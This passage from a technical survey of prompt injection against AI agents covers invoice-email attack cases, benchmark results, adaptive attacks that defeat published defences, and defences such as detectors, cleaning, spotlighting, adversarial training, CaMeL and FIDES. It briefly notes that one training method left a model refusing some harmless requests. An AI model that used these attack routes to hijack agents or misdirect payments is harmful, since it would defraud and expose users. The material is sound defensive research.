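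The zeros in the table show that older benchmarks that rely on fixed instructions have become less useful. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench are now mainly of historical interest, since their published results describe models from 2024 or earlier. AgentDojo remains more useful because researchers can replace its attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacks. AgentDojo also checks whether an agent can carry out the attacker's task when a user asks for it directly, which helps to distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that are unable to carry it out. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers.

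Among the web and desktop benchmarks, RedTeamCUA is the most informative for 2026 models. It distinguished Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6, and in its forum scenario the adaptive attacker succeeded against Qwen3.5-Plus in 16 of 24 cases within three attempts. WASP's limits on the attacker still make sense, but its attack success rates are low because the agents often got lost, so they don't show that newer agents are resistant. VPI-Bench's published results stop at models from 2025, though its replicas remain usable. OS-Harm is a poor choice for testing adaptive attacks because its judge is itself a model, which attacks designed to mislead models may also mislead.

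### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat reported that, in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

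With p = 0.178, the formula predicts a success rate of about 86% after ten attempts. After 200, it predicts a chance of about one in 10^17 that every attempt on a scenario has failed, but every attempt failed in 21.4% of scenarios.

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the overall success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k across all scenarios. This average is lower than the simple formula's prediction unless every scenario is equally difficult.

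Suppose attacks on two agents succeed 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. One agent is equally vulnerable in every scenario, so an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed in all of them. The other always fails in 17.8% of scenarios and never in the rest, so the attack success rate stays at 17.8% however often the attacker tries. Opus 4.6 lies between these extremes. The attacker may also have repeated approaches that had already failed, which would also slow the rise in the success rate. Learning between attempts can't explain the gap, because it would raise the success rate.

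Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

A vendor's figure for the success rate of a single attack attempt can badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that, even with safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, however, none of 200 attempts worked, so a score for one kind of interface is weak evidence about another.

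A published rate may also count either attempts or scenarios. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per browser environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If the successes all came from a few environments where every attempt worked, only about 1.4% of environments were compromised. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 76% were.

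### What the scores leave out

A benchmark with a few hundred cases is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten thousand attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only true success rates above about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

WASP, VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA all plant their attacks in content the agent reads, but real attackers may use other routes. An agent could score perfectly on all three benchmarks and still obey a malicious extension that fakes the user's clicks.

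A success rate also gives every success the same weight. In WASP, getting the agent to downvote a post counts as much as getting it to make the attacker an owner of the user's software project. *Who Pays the Price?* criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on whether an attack is feasible and neglecting whom it harms, since the same exploit can have very different consequences for different people.

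Harm from permitted actions is especially easy to miss. A benchmark would record case B as a completed task with no attack unless its designers had written a check for the account number. They could easily write one because they invented the supplier and know its correct account, but a real deployment may have no record of the correct account to check against.

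## Filtering and marking what the agent reads

Input-side defences try to stop an injection at the earliest point, by handling content before it reaches the model. There are three kinds. A detector decides whether content contains an injection, and the runtime withholds whatever the detector flags. A cleaner deletes the suspicious passage and passes on the rest. Marking keeps all the text but labels the untrusted parts so that the model can tell them apart from the user's request. All three work without access to the model's internals, so a developer can add them to an agent that runs on another company's model.

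### Detectors

A detector takes one piece of content, usually the result of a single tool call, and returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the runtime drops the content, or stops the task and asks a human. In the invoice task, the detector would receive the email's text before the agent does.

Most detectors are small language models trained for this one job. They need little compute and use none of the agent's own tokens. But many can process only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so the runtime has to split long pages into pieces, and each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge can compare the content with the user's request, but this requires a full model call for every tool result.

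Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors and two such judges on the kind of text agents receive. With no attacker present, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, so any alarm was false. Some detectors raised almost none, while one flagged 93% of the τ-bench tool results. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had changed. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo tool results, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

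Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless content, and counted the attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark built from emails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The best detector on the agent benchmarks, Horizon-Labs, was trained on text that resembles agents' inputs and shares no data with the three benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. The two judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks.

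A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform inside an agent, unless the test used the kind of input that agent reads. All of these attacks were also fixed texts, and Liu expects detection rates to fall when an attacker targets a particular detector.

### One malicious page in 10,000

Researchers often aim for a false-positive rate of 1%. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, describes setting thresholds to stay within that rate on 100 harmless queries. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are.

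Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, one of which is malicious. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 harmless pages and catch at most one real attack. Even if the detector never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 101 will be real. More generally, if r is the share of pages that are malicious, t the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is:

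rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Few tests are large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but at 95% confidence this rules out only rates above about 0.9%. To establish a rate of 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless results with no alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly argues that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy may still block too many legitimate inputs to be usable.

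The damage from false alarms depends on how the runtime handles flagged pages. If it asks the user about each one, the user will face about 100 pointless questions for each real attack and may well start approving everything. If it silently drops them, the agent loses about 100 pages that it might have needed.

### Cleaning

Cleaning reduces this damage because the agent keeps the rest of the page. It also lets the agent finish the user's task after a real attack.

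*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to detect injected instructions so that they can be removed. The runtime gives the model each tool result and asks whether it contains an injected instruction. If the model finds one, it quotes the passage. Code then locates the passage in the tool result, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. In case A, the agent would receive the invoice without the instruction to send files to a stranger.

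Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with four fixed attack texts, and counted a case as a successful attack if any of the four worked. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and cleaner, the attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero. The cleaner wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. With GPT-4o as the cleaner, the false-positive rate was 0.07%, which would mean about seven false alarms in the 10,000-page illustration. The GPT-4.1 agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack (72.0%, up from 64.3%), because it was no longer diverted to the attacker's tasks.

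These findings depend heavily on the cleaning model. With GPT-3.5 as the cleaner, 6.8% of attacks succeeded, but this rose to 34.5% when the researchers left out a definition of prompt injection. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, it instead missed 75.7% of contaminated results.

PromptArmor needs at least one extra model call per tool result, and the cleaner has to read everything the agent reads. The attacker's text might also mislead the cleaner, just as it might mislead a language model used to judge a benchmark.

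*AgentSentry*, a 2026 system, tests whether a suspicious passage actually changes what the agent does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe a runtime that saves the agent's state after each tool result, before the next action takes effect. It then reruns the model from that state without carrying anything out:

1. A fixed question replaces the user's request. It asks whether the content is trying to direct the agent, and the model quotes any passages that are.
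2. Ordinary code deletes those passages from a copy of the content.
3. The model receives the user's real request again, this time with the cleaned copy.
4. The runtime compares the action the model now proposes with the one it proposed originally.

In case A, the agent would propose sending the files while the instruction was present, but not once it was removed. The runtime would therefore discard that action and let the agent continue from the cleaned email. AgentSentry also looks for trends over three consecutive tool results, in case an attack takes effect gradually.

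With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the three models tested, compared with average success rates of 26% to 39% without a defence. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. For one set of 560 attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared cleaning with stopping the task at each alarm. No attack succeeded either way, but the agent completed 92.3% of the users' tasks with cleaning and 55.4% with stopping.

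On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and average token use from 4,654 to 11,698. This overhead would apply to every task, although few tasks contain an attack. AgentSentry was also less effective against attacks that unfolded over many documents or lay dormant in the agent's memory, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded. The three models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max) are old, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection AgentSentry would add to a current model.

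### Marking

Marking takes much less computation than filtering. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced three versions of it, called spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, ordinary code marks the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
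- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a special symbol, so the mark runs through the whole passage.
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a format such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Spotlighting needs no extra model call, only a longer input (Base64 lengthens a text by about a third). Hines and colleagues tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without spotlighting, the attack success rate was about 60%. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, so they recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

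An instruction to print one keyword is very different from a real attack on an agent. When Shi and colleagues tested delimiters on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell only from 54.5% to 51.5%. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could imitate them. Datamarking and encoding are harder to imitate, but they still depend on the model not following instructions in the marked text.

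### The Attacker Moves Second

According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers had generally designed and tested defences such as spotlighting against fixed, hand-written injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

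*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, from three families of automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all, regardless of the computation required. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited scoring errors.

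| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the content distracts a test model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
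| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model to resist injections | 100% and 96% |
| RPO, Circuit Breakers | Mainly resist jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker | 98% and 100% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

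As with the rehearsed attacks in *Conartist*, an ordinary attacker would probably do worse than the attacking program in the detector tests, because the program received the detector's score after each attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's agent would not see that score. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is better than the others.

Weaker attackers can still make progress. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking program six rounds per target, with only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and protected by PIGuard, a fixed attack had a 0% success rate, while the program's attacks reached 28.0%.

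Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But they found that combining several detectors did not stop their own.

### How later defences responded

Some newer designs assume that the attacker understands them. *PIPETTE* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the agent's architecture, its input format and the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise keeps only credentials secret from the attacker. Such defences can still fail, but they do not depend on their design staying secret.

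Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attack variants against AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. It stopped all the working variants designed around its fixed question. This is encouraging because MELON, another defence that reruns the agent, did badly once attackers knew how it worked. But 19 cases is a small sample, and the people who built the defence also designed the attacks.

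Other researchers have stopped relying on the model to resist injections and moved enforcement outside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls these a second generation of defences and criticises their evaluation for repeating the first generation's mistake of testing mostly against fixed attacks.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines the two approaches by cleaning the text and separately checking where each action is directed. If a target, such as a recipient or an account, appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request, the check allows it only if a read-only tool returned it in a dedicated field, as a contacts lookup might, or a fixed rule covers it. AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target on any of the three models tested. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning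 succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. SPILLWAY adds almost no model calls, so it avoids most of AgentSentry's overhead.

### Content on the screen

PromptArmor, AgentSentry and Liu's detectors were all tested on text returned by tools. A text detector can't classify words that reach the agent only as pixels in a screenshot.

The runtime could extract and check the words in each screenshot, but this would add work at every step and miss altered images like those in the AgentHijack tests, which contained no added words. Marking is also difficult because a label on the whole screenshot would apply to the buttons the agent needs as well as the attacker's text. Cleaning the screenshot would mean painting over part of it, which could hide one of those buttons. Developers can train classifiers on the images themselves, as Anthropic does, but a false alarm could leave the agent unable to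 continue.

### Instructions the agent should follow

A filter that looks for instructions in outside content will struggle when the user wants the agent to follow some of them. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In some tasks the user specifies everything, such as a change to a particular address. In others the user names the action but leaves the details to a document, as with "pay this bill". In the most open tasks, the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds, such as everything on an online to-do list.

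On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones. Two other filters showed the same pattern. An attacker who adds an item to a to-do list can phrase it like every other item, so a filter can't easily detect it from the wording. Giving a judge the user's request helps little, because the user asked the agent to do everything on the list.

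Wang and colleagues argue that common benchmarks hide this problem because the user's request fully specifies each task. A defence that ignores instructions in outside content can therefore score highly on both security and utility. In real use, the same defence would stop an agent from following a project's configuration file.

### False data

Case B is even harder because there is no instruction to find. A detector that flagged the email would also flag genuine invoices. Cleaning and marking don't help either, since the agent needs an account number to make the payment.

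The two attacks that got past AgentSentry in Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test each presented a plausible but false recipient as fact. AgentSentry can detect that an action depends on a passage that tries to direct the agent, but it cannot check whether a plausible value is true.

SPILLWAY's check might stop case B because it depends on where a value came from, regardless of the surrounding text. An account number in the body of an email would presumably fail, while one from a supplier database could pass. But the check would also block legitimate invoices from new suppliers who are not yet in the database. The developer could add a rule that accepts account numbers from emailed invoices, but that rule would also let the thief's invoice through.

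## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Filters and marks don't change the model, so it may still obey an injection that gets past them. Developers can also train the model on inputs where untrusted text contains instructions and the right response is to carry on with the user's task. In case A, a well-trained model would pay the invoice and ignore the instruction to send files to a stranger. Most agent builders can't do this training themselves, because they rent the strongest models from companies that don't let customers alter them this way.

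### What the model learns from

The early methods differ mainly in what they present to the model as a correct response.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes how to train a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs. The researchers used two kinds of training example. In the first, instructions at different levels agree. They split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" between levels and trained the model to answer all of it. In the second, the instructions conflict, and they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, which makes examples easy to produce but is wrong when a user wants the agent to work through an online to-do list. The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted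 some kinds of attack that were missing from its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) adds a fixed input format called a structured query. Ordinary code puts the request and the data in separate parts, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers then placed unrelated instructions in the data part of some training examples and trained the model to answer only the request. A StruQ model is trained on thousands of examples, whereas a model using spotlighting sees the marks only in its prompt.

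StruQ's training contains only right answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses preference training, which gives the model a right and a wrong answer to the same input. The input x contains an injection. The good answer y⁺ does what the user asked, and the bad answer y⁻ does what the injection asked. Training minimises this loss:

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

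Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely or the bad answer becomes less likely. Training never makes the bad answer impossible, and the loss applies only to inputs in the training set, so the model's behaviour on other inputs depends on how well it generalises.

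SecAlign initially kept attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in its training data. But the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* later succeeded against both StruQ and a model from the SecAlign line almost every time.

### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

One response is to let the attacker adapt during training as well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. Automated attackers repeatedly rewrote their injections in response to Gemini's behaviour, trying to make a tool-calling agent send out private details from the user's history. Google trained the model on injections produced this way, paired with responses that did what the user had asked, and then ran new attacks against the trained model. These succeeded less often, but some still worked. Google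 also found that a more capable model is not automatically more secure, and recommended keeping other defences around the model.

OpenAI automated more of the process. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company used self-play to train an attacking model called GPT-Red, rewarding it for finding attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes further training against such an attacker. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

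That is an eighteenfold drop, but GPT-Red supplied both the training and test attacks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI drew half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker that had produced no training data. It does not describe a similar split for injection.

A different test gives better evidence that the training generalises. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

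### The Gray Swan benchmark

Developers need tests written by others, and several now use Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers, drawing on a public competition in which people attacked leading models. The version in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and graphical computer use. The attacker tries to make the model do something irreversible, such as leak data, delete files or make an unintended payment. The testers selected 1,130 attacks from the competition entries, keeping those that tended to work on more than one model.

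Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison if anything favoured the competitors.

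The benchmark replaced an older Gray Swan test that Claude models had nearly saturated. OpenAI likewise dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

The 2.0% result is for fixed attacks. People invented these attacks by adapting to real models, but nobody had tuned them to Opus 5. Anthropic reports three further tests in which the attacker refines its approach.

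### The model alone and the model with safeguards

These further tests also separate the trained model from the software safeguards around it. In the coding and graphical tests, these are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

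The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, first for the model alone and then with safeguards. In every case the model reasons before it acts. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and graphical tests and 10 in the browser test.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Graphical computer use (14) | Browser (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 11, then 0 |
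| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23, then 15 | 7, then 8 | 81, then 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7, then 5 | 4, then 4 | 9, then 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8, then 11 | 4, then 3 | 71, then 0 |

Training made Opus 5 much more resistant to injected instructions than Opus 4.8. In the browser test without safeguards, the share of successful attack attempts fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Attackers still broke about one browser scenario in twelve within ten tries, so "near zero" is a poor description of Opus 5 without safeguards.

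The zeros in the browser column are largely due to auto mode, which cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5. With auto mode on, the test can therefore barely distinguish a model that resists injection from one that often obeys it. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one acts on inputs and the other on outputs. It reports no false-alarm rate with these results, so they don't show how much legitimate work auto mode blocks.

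Probes helped much less on the graphical interface. For Opus 5, they reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.54% to 0.25%, but attacks succeeded in the same number of scenarios. When the model acted without reasoning first, the success rate rose slightly with probes, from 0.39% to 0.43%, which Anthropic attributes to noise. The 0.54% rate is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in 13 tries. Because only 14 scenarios were tested, the true share of vulnerable scenarios is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 34%.

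Anthropic reports that a newer model, Fable 5.1, achieved the company's best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. This result is harder to attribute to training because the tests included a fallback, which users also encounter, where a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer instead.

### Who publishes what

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was the only developer to publish injection rates by type of interface, number of attempts and safeguards in use. Anthropic still gives the most detail on graphical computer use. OpenAI's Gray Swan results for Astra combine computer use with coding and tool use, so they don't show how the model performs on computer use alone. Google's account of defending Gemini reports tests on a tool-calling agent.

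OpenAI's Gray Swan result is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition and left Astra's safeguards on. Astra's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. Sol's rate was 27.0% in this test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the choice of attacks and settings can change the same model's score by several points.

*FrontierBreach*, an outside test from the security company PromptArmor, covers more of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4. The company shares its name with the cleaning method described earlier. The test plants attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and bases them on attacks the company has found in real products.

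| Model | Gray Swan, run by Anthropic (15 attempts) | Gray Swan, run by OpenAI (15 attempts) | FrontierBreach (5 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 was five times as high in FrontierBreach as in Anthropic's test, with a third as many attempts. PromptArmor sells security services and set out to find attacks that work on leading models, so its figures probably overstate what a typical attacker would achieve. The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models, around four percentage points, are too wide to rank them. The gap between companies is much clearer, with attacks succeeding in 50.0% of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight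 model, and in 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

### Can training be enough?

When the Opus 5 results came out, The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection in the browser. Injection can reasonably be treated as a minor risk, at least for the best products. Attack success rates against Opus fell roughly tenfold in one generation on both the browser and the graphical interface, and the browser environments had never appeared in training. Attackers in these tests could also try many times without risk, whereas Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make a real attacker easier to catch. Only months earlier, attacks on Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface had succeeded in most scenarios by the 200th attempt.

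Critics argue that training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks outside the test set. The Decoder also recalled OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved much since then, but a lower attack success rate doesn't answer his objection, which is about the lack of a guarantee.

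The best evidence for this view is that a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another. Mythos 5 had the lowest Gray Swan rate yet seen when Anthropic released it, and its 2.6% was still the second lowest when Opus 5 came out. In the browser test without safeguards, however, attackers succeeded against it in 55% of scenarios. The three GPT-5.6 models ranked in opposite orders on two tests. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Luna did best at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol did best at 20.0%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

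A low attack success rate also offers less protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 0.2% of attempts succeed, an email that reaches 10,000 agents will compromise about 20 of them. The true number could be much lower, because the Gray Swan attacks are unusually effective, or higher, if the attacker finds a weakness that the benchmark missed.

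Current evidence suggests that training has made injection much harder against a few models, and an attacker with one attempt against one user will probably fail. But none of these tests can put a limit on how bad the worst case could be, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to give an agent access to a company bank account. Consistent with this, Anthropic never runs Claude Cowork, the product used in the browser test, with the model's training as the only defence.

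Case B would be a problem even for a model that ranked its sources perfectly. Both answers in a SecAlign pair for this case would pay the invoice and differ only in the account number, and the model could not determine from the email which number was right.

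## Planning before the agent sees untrusted content

A trained model still reads the email and chooses the agent's actions, so the defence depends on how well the model separates the user's request from the attacker's text. Other defences split these jobs between two models. One plans the actions from the user's request alone, and the other reads the email but can't act. An injected instruction can still fool the second model, but that model can't add anything to the plan.

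### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the actions and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model works with these names and never receives the text they refer to.

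Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the email as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller gets the summary from the quarantined model, stores it as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user when the privileged model issues a command to display `$VAR2`. An instruction in the email could corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can take actions.

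Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model, because a category name from the list can't contain an injected instruction.

Willison nevertheless called the design "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one coding mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including any text the user has copied from an attacker.

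Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a further weakness. Willison (2025) illustrates it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, so the agent sends the document there. This is argument tampering, as in case B.

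### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. Its privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
email = get_invoice_email()
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account, amount and due date", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount, date=bill.due_date)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. A stranger could have written the email, so `email` is untrusted. Every field of `bill` is also untrusted, because the quarantined model extracted it from `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a security policy. In Willison's example, the policy always allows the agent to fetch an email, but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. For any other recipient, the system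 can ask the user.

The fixed plan and the policy protect against different attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity as keeping to a program fixed in advance from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes.

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity even with no policies, but it protects the values passed to tools only through policies that someone has to write and maintain. The planner also reads the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could corrupt the plan.

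Two outside teams have run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Kairos* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.4% with policies on and GPT-4.1 in both roles. The agent completed 40.4% of users' tasks when not under attack and 37.0% under attack. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. With SecureClaw's own defence, which keeps the usual step-by-step loop, the agent completed 59 of the same tasks. Both teams were promoting rival defences, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test setup, so CaMeL might do better if its designers ran it. However, the loss of utility is too large for the setup to explain entirely.

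CaMeL's policies also depend on the interpreter preserving every tag. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with attacks that tamper with data instead of giving instructions, and 23.1% succeeded. CaMeL's code dropped the untrusted tag when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, so the policies treated the attacker's data as safe. With strict tracking and precise policies, no attack succeeded. This flaw in the code could be fixed, but it shows that the interpreter belongs in the trusted computing base.

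### FIDES

CaMeL's planner must write the whole plan before it has any information about the data. FIDES, a Microsoft design, calls the planner again after every step, as an ordinary agent does, but restricts what the planner can read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each piece of data an integrity label recording whether it is trusted and a confidentiality label recording who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

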